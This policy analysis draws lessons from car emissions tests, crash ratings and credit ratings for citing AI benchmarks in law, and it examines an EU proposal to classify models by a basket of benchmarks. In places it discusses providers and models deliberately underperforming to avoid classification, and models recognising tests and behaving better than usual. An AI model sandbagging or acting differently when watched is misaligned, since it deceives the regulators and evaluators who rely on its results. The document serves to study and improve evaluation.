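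In the same figures, the gap was already growing before 2009, so the targets cannot have started that growth. Many EU countries also base car taxes on the official value, which gives manufacturers another reason to lower it. After 2015 the gap stopped growing. Tietge and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that manufacturers had already met their 2015 target and may have used up most of the test's flexibilities.

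Tietge and colleagues put the unexpected fuel cost for the average new-car buyer at about 400 euros a year, and cite an estimate that 11 countries lost 10 billion euros in tax in 2016. They also observe that manufacturers with less realistic figures could meet their targets more cheaply. This put manufacturers with more realistic figures at a disadvantage, like the honest developer in the invented example.

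### What followed the new driving test

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the cycle with a more realistic laboratory procedure, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which helped narrow the gap. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* that the gap in German drivers' records peaked at about 37% for cars registered in 2016 and was about 8% in 2018 for cars tested under the new procedure.

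The gap has been growing again since then. New cars have had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million of these cars. For cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, the gap was 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. The European Commission's own figures for 2021 are similar. According to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*, petrol cars emitted 23.7% more than their official value and diesel cars 18.1% more.

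Plug-in hybrids did far worse, emitting on average about five times their official value in 2023, mainly because the procedure overestimates how much of the distance people drive on electricity. Díaz and colleagues calculate that average official emissions for all cars other than zero-emission vehicles fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while their average emissions on the road fell by only 1%.

ACEA, the European carmakers' association, called the ICCT's driver-reported data not fully representative, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. Data from the meters largely answer that objection because they do not depend on volunteers to record what they buy. The meters also show a larger gap than the 11% to 12% in the drivers' records for the same years.

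Even a well-documented fault can be hard to correct. A further correction to the official values is due in 2027, but electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Updating a cited test can therefore become a political question, though the draft alone doesn't show that the manufacturers who benefit from the test were behind the proposal.

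Evidence from the United States offers some support for field checks. Brave New Europe's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* quotes Uwe Tietge of the ICCT as saying that the fuel consumption gap had grown much less in the US than in Europe. He linked this to independent tests of cars in use, long standard practice in the US. The two markets also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference the checks explain.

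### Crash ratings and credit ratings

Crash tests show how engineers may improve only the part of a car that a test covers. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. In 2016 it ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating, "good", on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a "good" rating on the passenger's side, and one would have received the lowest rating, "poor". The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings the following year.

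Manufacturers have a commercial reason to pursue these consumer ratings but no legal duty to achieve them. Drivers gained real protection, and the result does not mean that the test made passengers less safe. But a buyer who took the rating to cover the whole car was mistaken about half of the front.

The law itself created the dependence on credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to use ratings from recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. Other rules then used ratings too, including to limit what money-market funds could buy. A high rating now had regulatory value as well as being information for investors, and the issuers who wanted it also paid the agencies. Banks could adjust a bundle of mortgages until it qualified for the top grade. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the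 mortgage securities that the agency Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

Congress responded in 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act. It gave federal agencies a year to review their rules for reliance on credit ratings, and required them to replace the references with whatever standard of creditworthiness they considered appropriate. The SEC was still removing references in 2023. Regulators often replaced a rating with a duty on firms to make their own assessment, which is harder to check than a rating.

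### Which parts of the comparison hold for AI

The closest parallel with the driving cycle is control over the test conditions. Carmakers supplied the resistance settings for the rollers, and an AI provider could similarly influence its results if the rule does not specify how to run the benchmark. Legislators also attached penalties to a procedure created for another purpose, and a drafter who picks a well-cited research benchmark would do much the same.

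The crash tests suggest that developers may improve only what a benchmark covers. A refusal test in English, for example, may lead them to improve refusals in English but not in other languages. Credit ratings are a weaker parallel, since a rating is an agency's opinion of a particular bond, while every model gets the same benchmark questions. The ratings are more useful for showing that once dozens of rules rely on one measure, dropping it means replacing it in each rule.

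The comparison with cars is weakest on measurement in the field. A meter records fuel in litres, a unit everyone agrees on. Unsafe answers are harder to measure because no meter records them, people disagree about which answers are unsafe, and a provider may never hear of the harm that follows one. The ICCT could establish a gap of 39% because it had a trustworthy figure for real-world fuel use. An authority that relied on benchmark X might have no comparable figure, so a gap of the same size could go unnoticed.

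A fixed AI test would probably lose its value sooner than the driving cycle did. The European gap took 16 years to grow from 8% to 39%, partly because manufacturers redesign a car only every few years. AI developers release new models within months, and AI tests are also open to contamination, which has no real equivalent in the driving cycle.

Where the law allows it, however, an AI test should be easier to renew than the driving cycle was, because a benchmark's keepers can replace prompts without building new laboratories and an authority can run the test on a model remotely as often as it likes. But Esposito and Zhang argue that tests for the strongest models need increasingly difficult items, which only a small number of experts can write, and that the cost of each new item rises faster as models improve. Their argument concerns capability tests and may apply less to a refusal test, where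 an ordinary request can still reveal an unsafe model.

### Two warnings about benchmarks in regulation

*The Benchmark Ceiling* is a working paper that treats a benchmark as an instrument that wears out. In its model, a score is the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise divided by the benchmark's validity:

score = quality + bias + (noise ÷ validity)

If a test's validity falls by half, the noise in its score doubles. Validity is a weighted sum over the test's items. An item adds most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, less as developers become able to predict it, and nothing once they have completely tuned their models to it. A regulator that keeps the same pass mark is therefore relying on a score that becomes less informative each year.

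Esposito and Zhang conclude from this that benchmark compliance is an unreliable basis for rules if saturation, contamination and strategic design are pervasive. They would keep live test items secret but open the institution behind the test to scrutiny, including how it chooses its experts and when it retires an item.

The paper's reasoning is clear, but most of its conclusions follow from its model's assumptions. It does not estimate how quickly any benchmark loses validity, and leaves that question to future research. Its data on pay for more than 1,000 professionals on the hiring platform micro1 support the narrower claim that people who can do the hardest evaluation work are scarce. Its examples of rules that depend on benchmarks are the EU AI Act, the UK AI Safety Institute's evaluations and a US executive order that is no longer in force. These examples show official interest in benchmark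 results, but the Act does not yet tie compliance to a particular test.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, a philosophical paper about power, Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks become de facto standards through choices that are mostly defensible one by one. A researcher reports the expected score, a reviewer asks for it, and a company advertises it. A poor test can therefore stay in use without anyone acting in bad faith. The well-funded laboratories that do best under this arrangement have the most power to change it and little reason to do so. Branford and Kraft want regulators to rely on recurring evaluations of particular uses, with public participation, rather than on vague calls for monitoring by benchmark.

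They overstate what the law already requires. They say the AI Act requires benchmarking of the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, and that the result determines whether a system may enter the market. Article 15 requires suitable levels of all three but leaves the choice of test open.

Two examples of benchmark gaming come from marketing. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and then used o3's score on it to promote the model. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which created the test, kept their partnership secret until the release, and OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train on the test. Both cases show that developers will seek an advantage even when only reputation and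 sales are at stake, and a legal consequence would presumably strengthen the motive.

Neither paper documents a developer gaming an AI safety benchmark that a law cites, but binding citations are so rare that developers have had little opportunity to do so. The nearest case is the limit xAI set for its models' scores on MASK. That limit was in a company policy, not a law, and xAI's published scores are not enough to determine whether it had tuned its models to the test.

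## A worked case: the European proposal to classify models by a basket of benchmarks

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), outside experts Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren suggest a formula and a threshold that an EU regulator could use to classify models by named benchmarks. The formula would combine a model's results on several tests into one score. A model that reached the threshold would count as having "high-impact capabilities", which under Article 51 of the AI Act would put it in the systemic-risk class, with heavier safety duties.

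The three experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. It is advice and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The experts also leave open whether their method would be suitable for the legal classification. The tests measure general capability, such as mathematics and programming. None is a safety benchmark, although the results could determine which models must undergo safety evaluations.

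### The six benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues set five criteria for including a benchmark:

- Acceptance: researchers and developers generally use it. One possible sign is more than 100 citations.
- Generality: it measures general capability, or adds a skill that the other tests miss.
- Not saturated: the three most capable models are not all within 1 percentage point of the maximum score.
- Public: if providers are to test their own models, they can obtain every question.
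- Cheap: as a rough guide, it costs no more than $1,000 to run and takes one skilled person no more than three days.

They acknowledge that signs of acceptance such as citation counts can be arbitrary and easy to cherry-pick, so they would leave the final decision to whoever selects the tests. They selected six benchmarks themselves.

| Benchmark | What the model does |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answers general-knowledge questions with ten options each |
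| GPQA-diamond | Answers questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes |
| MATH-level-5 | Solves problems from the hardest of five levels of a mathematics test |
| HumanEval | Writes short computer programs |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 of its 500 problems) | Fixes real faults in open-source software |
| MLE-bench (a shorter "lite" version) | Carries out machine-learning engineering tasks |

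The criteria partly conflict. The questions in a well-accepted public test have had time to get into training data, so the experts suggest that the authority could add hidden test sets. To stay within the cost limit, they cut SWE-bench Verified to 50 problems. Each problem is then worth 2 percentage points, and a model that solves 40 of them scores 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

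### From a table of scores to a threshold

The worked example uses only the first four benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran them on 33 models and turned the results into a formula as follows:

1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by a measure of its spread.
3. They applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so the experts interpret this sum as general capability.
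4. They converted the weights so that anyone can apply them to ordinary benchmark results.
5. They chose a reference model and used its score as the threshold.

The result is:

score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

Each result goes in as a fraction, so 73.5% becomes 0.735. An average model from the table scores about 0, and a model with perfect marks scores 4.90. As an illustration, the experts used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which gives a threshold of 0.99. With the weights above, GPT-4o's results come to 1.44 + 1.91 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25, or 0.98. The difference comes from rounding, but drafters should notice it, because a rule that combined the rounded weights with a threshold of 0.99 would exclude GPT-4o, the model that defines the threshold.

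| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |
| Invented model | 64% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.96 |

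The four weights are almost equal on a common scale, so the statistics add less than they appear to. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that a simple average would probably correlate closely with their score, and they offer a version along those lines for an authority that wants something easier to explain. A provider's lawyer could check an average by hand, which is a good reason to prefer it in a legal text.

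The experts also tested how stable the ranking is by removing one benchmark at a time. The new rankings agreed closely with the original, with a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.93 (1 means two rankings are identical). This suggests that the overall ranking doesn't depend much on any one benchmark, though the experts describe the analysis as preliminary. But a small change in one score can still change how a model near the threshold is classified. Mistral Large scores only 0.05 less than GPT-4o, and 2 more points on GPQA-diamond would have taken it over the threshold.

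The choice of reference model matters far more than the choice of weights. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. If the reference had been o1-preview, only two would have qualified. The experts treat this choice as a matter of law, policy and risk, and leave it to the enforcement authority.

The proposal also includes a cheaper, tiered version with illustrative percentages. In step 1, the provider runs only MMLU-Pro, and a model that scores below 65% leaves the procedure without being classed as high-impact. Step 2 adds GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimums of 40% and 45%. The wording is unclear about whether a model leaves if it misses either minimum or only if it misses both. The remaining models take the other benchmarks in step 3, and only then is the combined score calculated.

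None of the nine models at or above the threshold would have left early. But the invented model in the table, with 64% on MMLU-Pro and perfect marks on the other three tests, leaves at step 1, even though its score of 3.96 is four times the threshold and higher than any real model's in the study. Such uneven results are unlikely in an honest test, because the four scores tend to rise together, but a provider could produce them on purpose.

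### Why a provider might want a low score

Because a high score on the basket brings extra duties, a provider has a reason to make its model score lower. A 10-point drop on GPQA-diamond, which has the largest weight, lowers the combined score by 0.33. A score only 4 points lower on that test could have kept Qwen2.5-72B from being classified.

A strong model would have to lose many more points. Under the formula alone, o3-mini would have to drop about 65 points on GPQA-diamond, and nobody would believe the resulting score of between 1% and 2%. With the tiers, a drop of just over 14 points on MMLU-Pro is enough, because it puts the model below 65% and excludes it at step 1, even though its combined score would still be about 2.7. The first tier lets one test decide the result, which gives up the main advantage of a basket. MMLU-Pro costs little to run, so an authority could carry out this step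 itself.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect some providers to try this and propose several safeguards. One is reputation, because a low benchmark score makes a model look weak to customers. This probably works for a company's best model, but not for a mid-range model near the threshold, since few customers would notice a 4-point drop. A company could also advertise a result from its most favourable settings and send the authority a lower one from the prescribed settings.

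Another safeguard is a ban on training a model on the test questions, whether to raise or to lower its score. The experts would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. The Commission now has a whistleblower tool for the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. However, a provider could train a model to do badly on questions of the same type without using the test itself.

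The experts also think the authority should set out exactly how to run each test. For the four question-and-answer tests, they specify that the model reasons step by step, sees no worked examples and runs at a fixed randomness setting. MMLU-Pro needs one run, while the other three use the average of three runs. But they don't specify a maximum answer length, so a provider that wanted a low score could set a short one and still follow the instructions. In the experts' own data, DeepSeek-R1, a model built for long reasoning, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens (the units of text that a model produces) before it gave an answer. They acknowledge that this part of the experiment was broken.

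The proposal's strongest safeguard is a rule that the authority's result prevails if the authority gets substantially better performance using the methods the provider claims to have used. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to run its own evaluations since 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It could use that power to catch a provider that ran the test carelessly or set a short answer limit. But the authority would get the same low score from a model trained to underperform, and might also get it from a model that underperforms of its own accord. The proposal does not discuss theAI model underperforming of its own accord.

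The Act's compute threshold limits the damage because it applies whatever a model scores, so underperformance mainly helps providers of smaller models. It could also help providers of larger models indirectly, because the European Commission's *Article 52* allows a provider whose model meets the high-impact condition to argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A low score on an official basket would be useful evidence for that argument.

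If a model has memorised the answers to GPQA-diamond, its score overstates its capability, and the authority may impose duties that the model does not warrant. The provider would then have a reason to report the contamination. It would not have that reason on a refusal test, where contamination helps the model pass.

### The basket since 2025

Hobbhahn and colleagues already had doubts about two of the four benchmarks in their formula. They thought MMLU-Pro might be almost saturated, although they expected some room for improvement when models are tested without elaborate prompting. They also thought it plausible that HumanEval no longer distinguished the leading models by May 2025. Yet HumanEval's three best scores in their table, 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, did not make it saturated under their own rule. The rule therefore keeps a test in the formula for some time after experts begin to distrust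 it.

The highest GPQA-diamond score in the table was 71.7%, and the experts called the test clearly unsaturated as of February 2025. They added that some of its questions might be unanswerable or have wrong answers in the key. If even 2% of the questions had such flaws, a model could not legitimately score within 1 point of the maximum, and the benchmark would never count as saturated unless the regulator used its discretion to lower the ceiling.

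The clearest failure since then is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in 2024 from an older set of programming problems. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. On 23 February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty problems and contamination as the reasons.

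The company audited 138 problems, or 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited problems. In one case, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used any other name.

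To test for contamination, OpenAI used one model to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced details of both when given only a problem's identification number.

Neither fault would have triggered the saturation rule. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, still 19 points below the maximum. The audit's 59.4% corresponds to 82 faulty problems. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, still nearly 3 points above the best model's score. A regulator that strictly followed the rule would therefore have kept the test after its creator had abandoned it.

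OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in how people measure coding ability. But the research organisation Epoch AI has also reviewed the benchmark, and its review, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The replacement did not last either. In February OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. It withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision found 200 faulty tasks among the 731 in the public set, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Scores on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

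### Whether six-monthly updates would be enough

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the authority revise the benchmarks, thresholds and testing instructions every six months. Suppose the EU had put their basket into force when the JRC announced the study in October 2025. OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified in February, about seven weeks before the first update would have been due. If the authority had followed the company's advice and switched to SWE-Bench Pro in April, it would have learned in July that the new test was also faulty, three months before the next update.

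Six months is therefore a sensible interval for routine changes but too long to keep a test that has failed. An authority would also need the power to suspend a benchmark between updates. If every change required a delegated act, the legal procedure alone could take much of the six months.

A basket makes such failures less serious. The ranking barely changed when the experts removed any one of the four benchmarks in the example, so an authority could suspend one and keep using the rest. The experts did not run the same check on SWE-bench Verified or MLE-bench, which are not in the formula.

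Replacing a benchmark also means recalculating the weights. These come from a table of models and scores, so somebody has to run the new test on every model in the table, repeat the statistical analysis and set a new threshold. Developers may have withdrawn some of the older models by then. Scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

The threshold has to rise as models improve, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The experts used GPT-4o as the reference for February 2025, but by July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. As the threshold rises, it reaches the range where scores on a saturated test no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

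Hobbhahn and colleagues expect some models to drop out of the high-impact group when the threshold rises. Such a model would be as capable as before, and perhaps have more users, but its provider could escape the extra duties because competitors had released something better. That may fit the Act's definition, but it is hard to justify if the purpose is to control what the model can do.

### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

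Another weakness of the basket is that a model's general capability does not determine how dangerous it is. A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), proposes a "dual trigger", in which safety benchmarks would count towards the classification alongside general capability. A model could then attract attention because, for example, it readily helps with cyberattacks, even if it is mediocre at mathematics.

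The proposal has two tiers to keep costs down. Every general-purpose model would take the capability basket, plus some quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Models that score above a minimum, or that providers intend for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take more thorough safety tests. The rest would generally be exempt unless the quick tests raised a warning.

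This arrangement undercuts the reason for having a second trigger. Suppose a model has modest general abilities but gives unusually good help with biological weapons. It falls below the capability minimum and raises no warning about manipulation or loss of control, so it never takes the biological test. To catch such a model, an authority would have to put at least a short biological test in the first tier.

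The first tier also relies on the less developed tests. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity evaluation quite mature but says the measurement of manipulation and loss of control is in its early stages. One of his examples of a manipulation test is MakeMePay, in which one AI model tries to persuade another to hand over money. A model's success on this test may reveal little about how well it would manipulate a person.

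Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations but acknowledges that many cover only a narrow problem, and that many use questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. A broader benchmark, AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard and mixes public and private prompts to make gaming harder. Many models gave unsafe responses to more than 10% of its prompts. Vanschoren thinks such results are useful but that a single number cannot establish a model's risk, so he wants red-teaming as well. Unlike the capability study, his proposal gives no formula or threshold for the safety tests.

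With both triggers in force, a provider that wanted to avoid classification would aim for low capability scores and good safety scores. A model that refuses a large share of questions could get both, whether or not it was safe in use, so the authority would have to test capability with refusals switched off or count refusals separately.

Vanschoren would have safety benchmarks updated every six months too, because he expects any fixed test to become obsolete as models advance. Safety tests may need more preparation than the capability basket, because he wants specialists such as biologists and cybersecurity experts to help develop them.

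### What the Commission has done

The Commission has not publicly adopted either proposal. When the Joint Research Centre (2025) announced the two studies and four others, it said only that it expected the findings to inform policy and regulatory work. The European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still names no benchmark and keeps the same compute threshold.

The Commission does not appear to be prioritising a basket this year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, in which the Commission prioritised a review of the compute threshold over the criteria for systemic risk. Even that review has been slow. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update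 but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected dozens of models to exceed the existing threshold within months.

That could strengthen the case for benchmarks, since a compute threshold that covers dozens of models no longer identifies the most advanced ones. It also shows how hard regular revision would be. The Commission has kept a single number unchanged as more models exceeded it, and the basket would require it to revise several tests, their weights and a threshold twice a year.

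Some of the necessary institutions now exist. The Brussels Times reports that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting, and the panel could advise on which benchmarks to use. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office has also begun to use its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some about model safety and independent external evaluations.

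The AI Office might be able to use the basket without a new legal act. Article 51 already allows assessment by benchmarks, so officials could consult these tests when they examine a particular model. This practice would be easier to revise than a published formula, but harder for outsiders to see. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but does not require the list to include the tests or scores behind each decision.

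## Writing a requirement that names the property instead of the test

An authority that adopted the European basket would have to revise its tests, weights and threshold about twice a year. A drafter can avoid much of that work by stating the property a model must have and the evidence needed to prove it, so that the tests can change while the rule stays the same. The ministry did this with its 2% ceiling on unsafe answers, but it didn't specify what counts as unsafe or how many requests to sample. A tighter version might read: "The provider shall show that unsafe answers are below 2%, with 95% confidence, on prompts the developer has not seen."

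This wording gives no benchmark legal status, but it is too short to enforce on its own because a provider and an inspector could disagree about almost every term.

### Six decisions for the drafter

The drafter has to settle these points in the clause or in an annex:

1. The property: what makes an answer unsafe, with marking instructions for borderline answers.
2. The conditions of use: which product, users, languages and kinds of conversation the limit covers.
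3. The acceptable rate: how many unsafe answers the authority will tolerate, and whether some harms need a stricter limit.
4. The confidence: how sure the authority must be that the true rate is below the limit.
5. The quality of the evidence: who chooses the prompts, who grades the answers and what records the provider keeps.
6. The power to reject: who may refuse the evidence, and on what grounds.

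Defining the property is difficult when the same answer could help a student or a poisoner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 such chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. The marking instructions determine whether those answers count as unsafe. If the ministry counted them all as failures, providers would have a reason to make their models refuse chemistry students' questions. A model that refused every request would meet the 2% limit, so the clause also needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests.

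The conditions of use should match the product the public gets, including the provider's filters and standing instructions. If most users write in Polish and exchange twenty messages with the chatbot, a test that asks single questions in English is poor evidence.

Whether 2% is strict or generous depends on how many people use the product and how bad the harm is. A chatbot that receives 50,000 dangerous requests a month could give 1,000 unsafe answers and still comply. A model can also pass despite a serious weakness. Suppose 5% of the prompts concern self-harm, and a model answers 30% of those unsafely and all the others safely. Its overall rate is 1.5%, so it passes. The ministry could set separate limits for the gravest harms, but each would need its own sample of prompts.

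If the authority cannot reject evidence, the provider's own conclusion stands. An inspector might find, for example, that the grader accepted an answer that named a dose of sleeping tablets. The authority should be able to reject that evidence even though the reported figures satisfy the clause, and it should have to give written reasons that the provider can challenge.

### How many prompts are enough

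Suppose a model's true rate of unsafe answers is 2%. The chance that it answers one random prompt safely is 0.98, and the chance that it answers *n* independent prompts all safely is 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls to 4.9% at 149 prompts. If the provider tests 149 prompts and finds no unsafe answer, the authority can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%. Dividing 3 by the limit (0.02) gives a good approximation of the number of prompts needed, in this case 150.

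A provider that expects some failures needs a larger sample. With five unsafe answers, it needs 523 prompts by the exact calculation, or about 526 by a common approximation.

| Unsafe answers allowed | Prompts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% | 79% |
| 5 | 523 | 58% | 95% |

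The smallest test is cheap to run, but a model with half the permitted rate would fail it almost four times out of five. The same model would pass a 523-prompt test more often than not, so a careful provider may choose to pay for the larger sample.

The confidence requirement makes the ceiling much harder to meet. Ten unsafe answers to 500 prompts is a measured rate of 2%, which would satisfy a bare ceiling of "no more than 2%". To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, a provider with ten failures would need about 845 prompts.

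The provider must choose its sample size before the test and report every run. A model with a true rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of passing the 149-prompt test by luck. If the provider could draw a new sample after each failure and report only the pass, it would have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

These figures hold only if the prompts are a random sample from a population that the rule defines, such as "requests for dangerous help that members of the public send to chatbots in the country's official languages". Someone then has to compile a representative list of those requests, perhaps from anonymised records of real conversations. A random draw from benchmark X's 500 prompts would support a claim only about benchmark X.

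NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy", which is performance beyond that set. Executive Gov reports that, according to NIST, the two measures may differ and need different calculations. A provider that quotes the margin of error for the fixed set will usually overstate what it knows about performance on real requests.

The prompts also have to be independent. If a provider writes 15 scenarios and words each one ten ways, it has 150 prompts. But if results on different wordings of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, those prompts give only about as much information as 27 independent ones. Finding no failures would then rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%.

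Grading errors can distort the result in either direction. If the grader catches only 80% of unsafe answers, a model with a true rate of 2.4% appears to have one of 1.9%. The provider would then need 186 prompts without a detected failure, instead of 149. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as unsafe, it adds about five failures to a 523-prompt test, which is all the test allows. The provider should measure the grader's errors against human marks and adjust the sample before the test.

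A test result applies to the version the provider tested, so the clause should list the changes to the model, filters or instructions that require a new test.

### Evidence rules in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a useful model for specifying the quality of evidence. Appendix 3 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The chapter's glossary defines these terms and lists ways to demonstrate them, which the ministry could adapt.

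| Quality | Meaning | Evidence the ministry could request |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible in the test setting | Sample size and statistical power; proof that test prompts stayed out of training data; agreement between graders |
| External validity | The result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test | An account of how the test differs from real use and how varied it is |
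| Reproducibility | Other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Prompts, code and settings for the authority; a repeat by an independent team |

Appendix 3 also covers elicitation, the technical work of bringing out what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators must at least match the efforts of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also test the model as the provider expects customers to use it, including with any connected tools. If a user could get dangerous advice by asking for it as part of a story, a test made up only of blunt questions would make the model look safer than it is.

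Evaluators must also try to reduce the risk that a model deceives them. The glossary's definition of deception includes a model that notices a test and underperforms, but on a refusal test the worry is that the model will behave *better* than usual. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may change its behaviour in this way and may recognise a test without saying so. The ministry's prompts should therefore look like ordinary messages.

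The Code specifies the people and resources that evaluations need. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A qualified evaluator might have a relevant doctorate, three years' relevant work experience, or a published evaluation method. The team should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A provider that searches early for the required outside evaluators and finds none can continue without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

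Appendix 3 sets no minimum sample, error rate or level of confidence. The glossary requires only that samples be "large enough", and a provider could argue that 50 prompts qualify. Even with no failures in 50 prompts, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%. An inspector can use the Code's qualities to judge whether to believe a result, but the provider also needs numbers to know what result it must reach, so the ministry's clause needs both.

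During development, providers can also run lighter tests, such as automated ones, that need not follow the full rules in Appendix 3. A ministry could make the same distinction and require the strict test only for release and major updates.

### How "state of the art" can bring a familiar benchmark back

The Code often requires methods that are at least "state of the art", so the requirement can become stricter as the science advances without being amended. But a benchmark in customary use could still become the de facto requirement again.

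The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at the time. "State of the art" goes further and means the forefront of research, governance and technology. Where the Code requires the state of the art, a provider cannot justify an old test just because its competitors run it. But some duties require only what is "appropriate", which best practice can satisfy, so providers' own practices help set the standard for those duties.

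Providers must be able to justify their choice of method if the AI Office asks. As with the "light-weight benchmarks" of Appendix 2, the easiest choice to defend would probably be a test that other developers already use. An official who objected would have to show that a better method existed and that the provider could have used it.

The memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap. Its 17 authors include Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of one of the working groups that wrote the Code. The Future Society's 2026 presentation of the memo says that neither the Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art, who should help decide, or how to resolve competing claims. The memo proposes treating the state of the art as a process that the wider community of experts moves forward.

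That would make any single benchmark less likely to become entrenched, because experts could replace it as soon as they found something better. But someone has to run the process and settle disputes. Until the AI Office or another body does so, the provider makes the first and usually the only judgement.

A drafter who wants to use the phrase "state of the art" can limit the problem by adding two sentences: "A method is not state of the art merely because other providers use it. The provider shall name the alternatives it considered and explain why its chosen method measures the property better."

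### American and international guidance

NIST took comments on its draft AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 and did not plan to publish them. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations and report results. It is voluntary and mainly for technical staff, though NIST expects it to help AI buyers too. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), signed by civil-rights and civil-society groups, praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and asked NIST to expand it.

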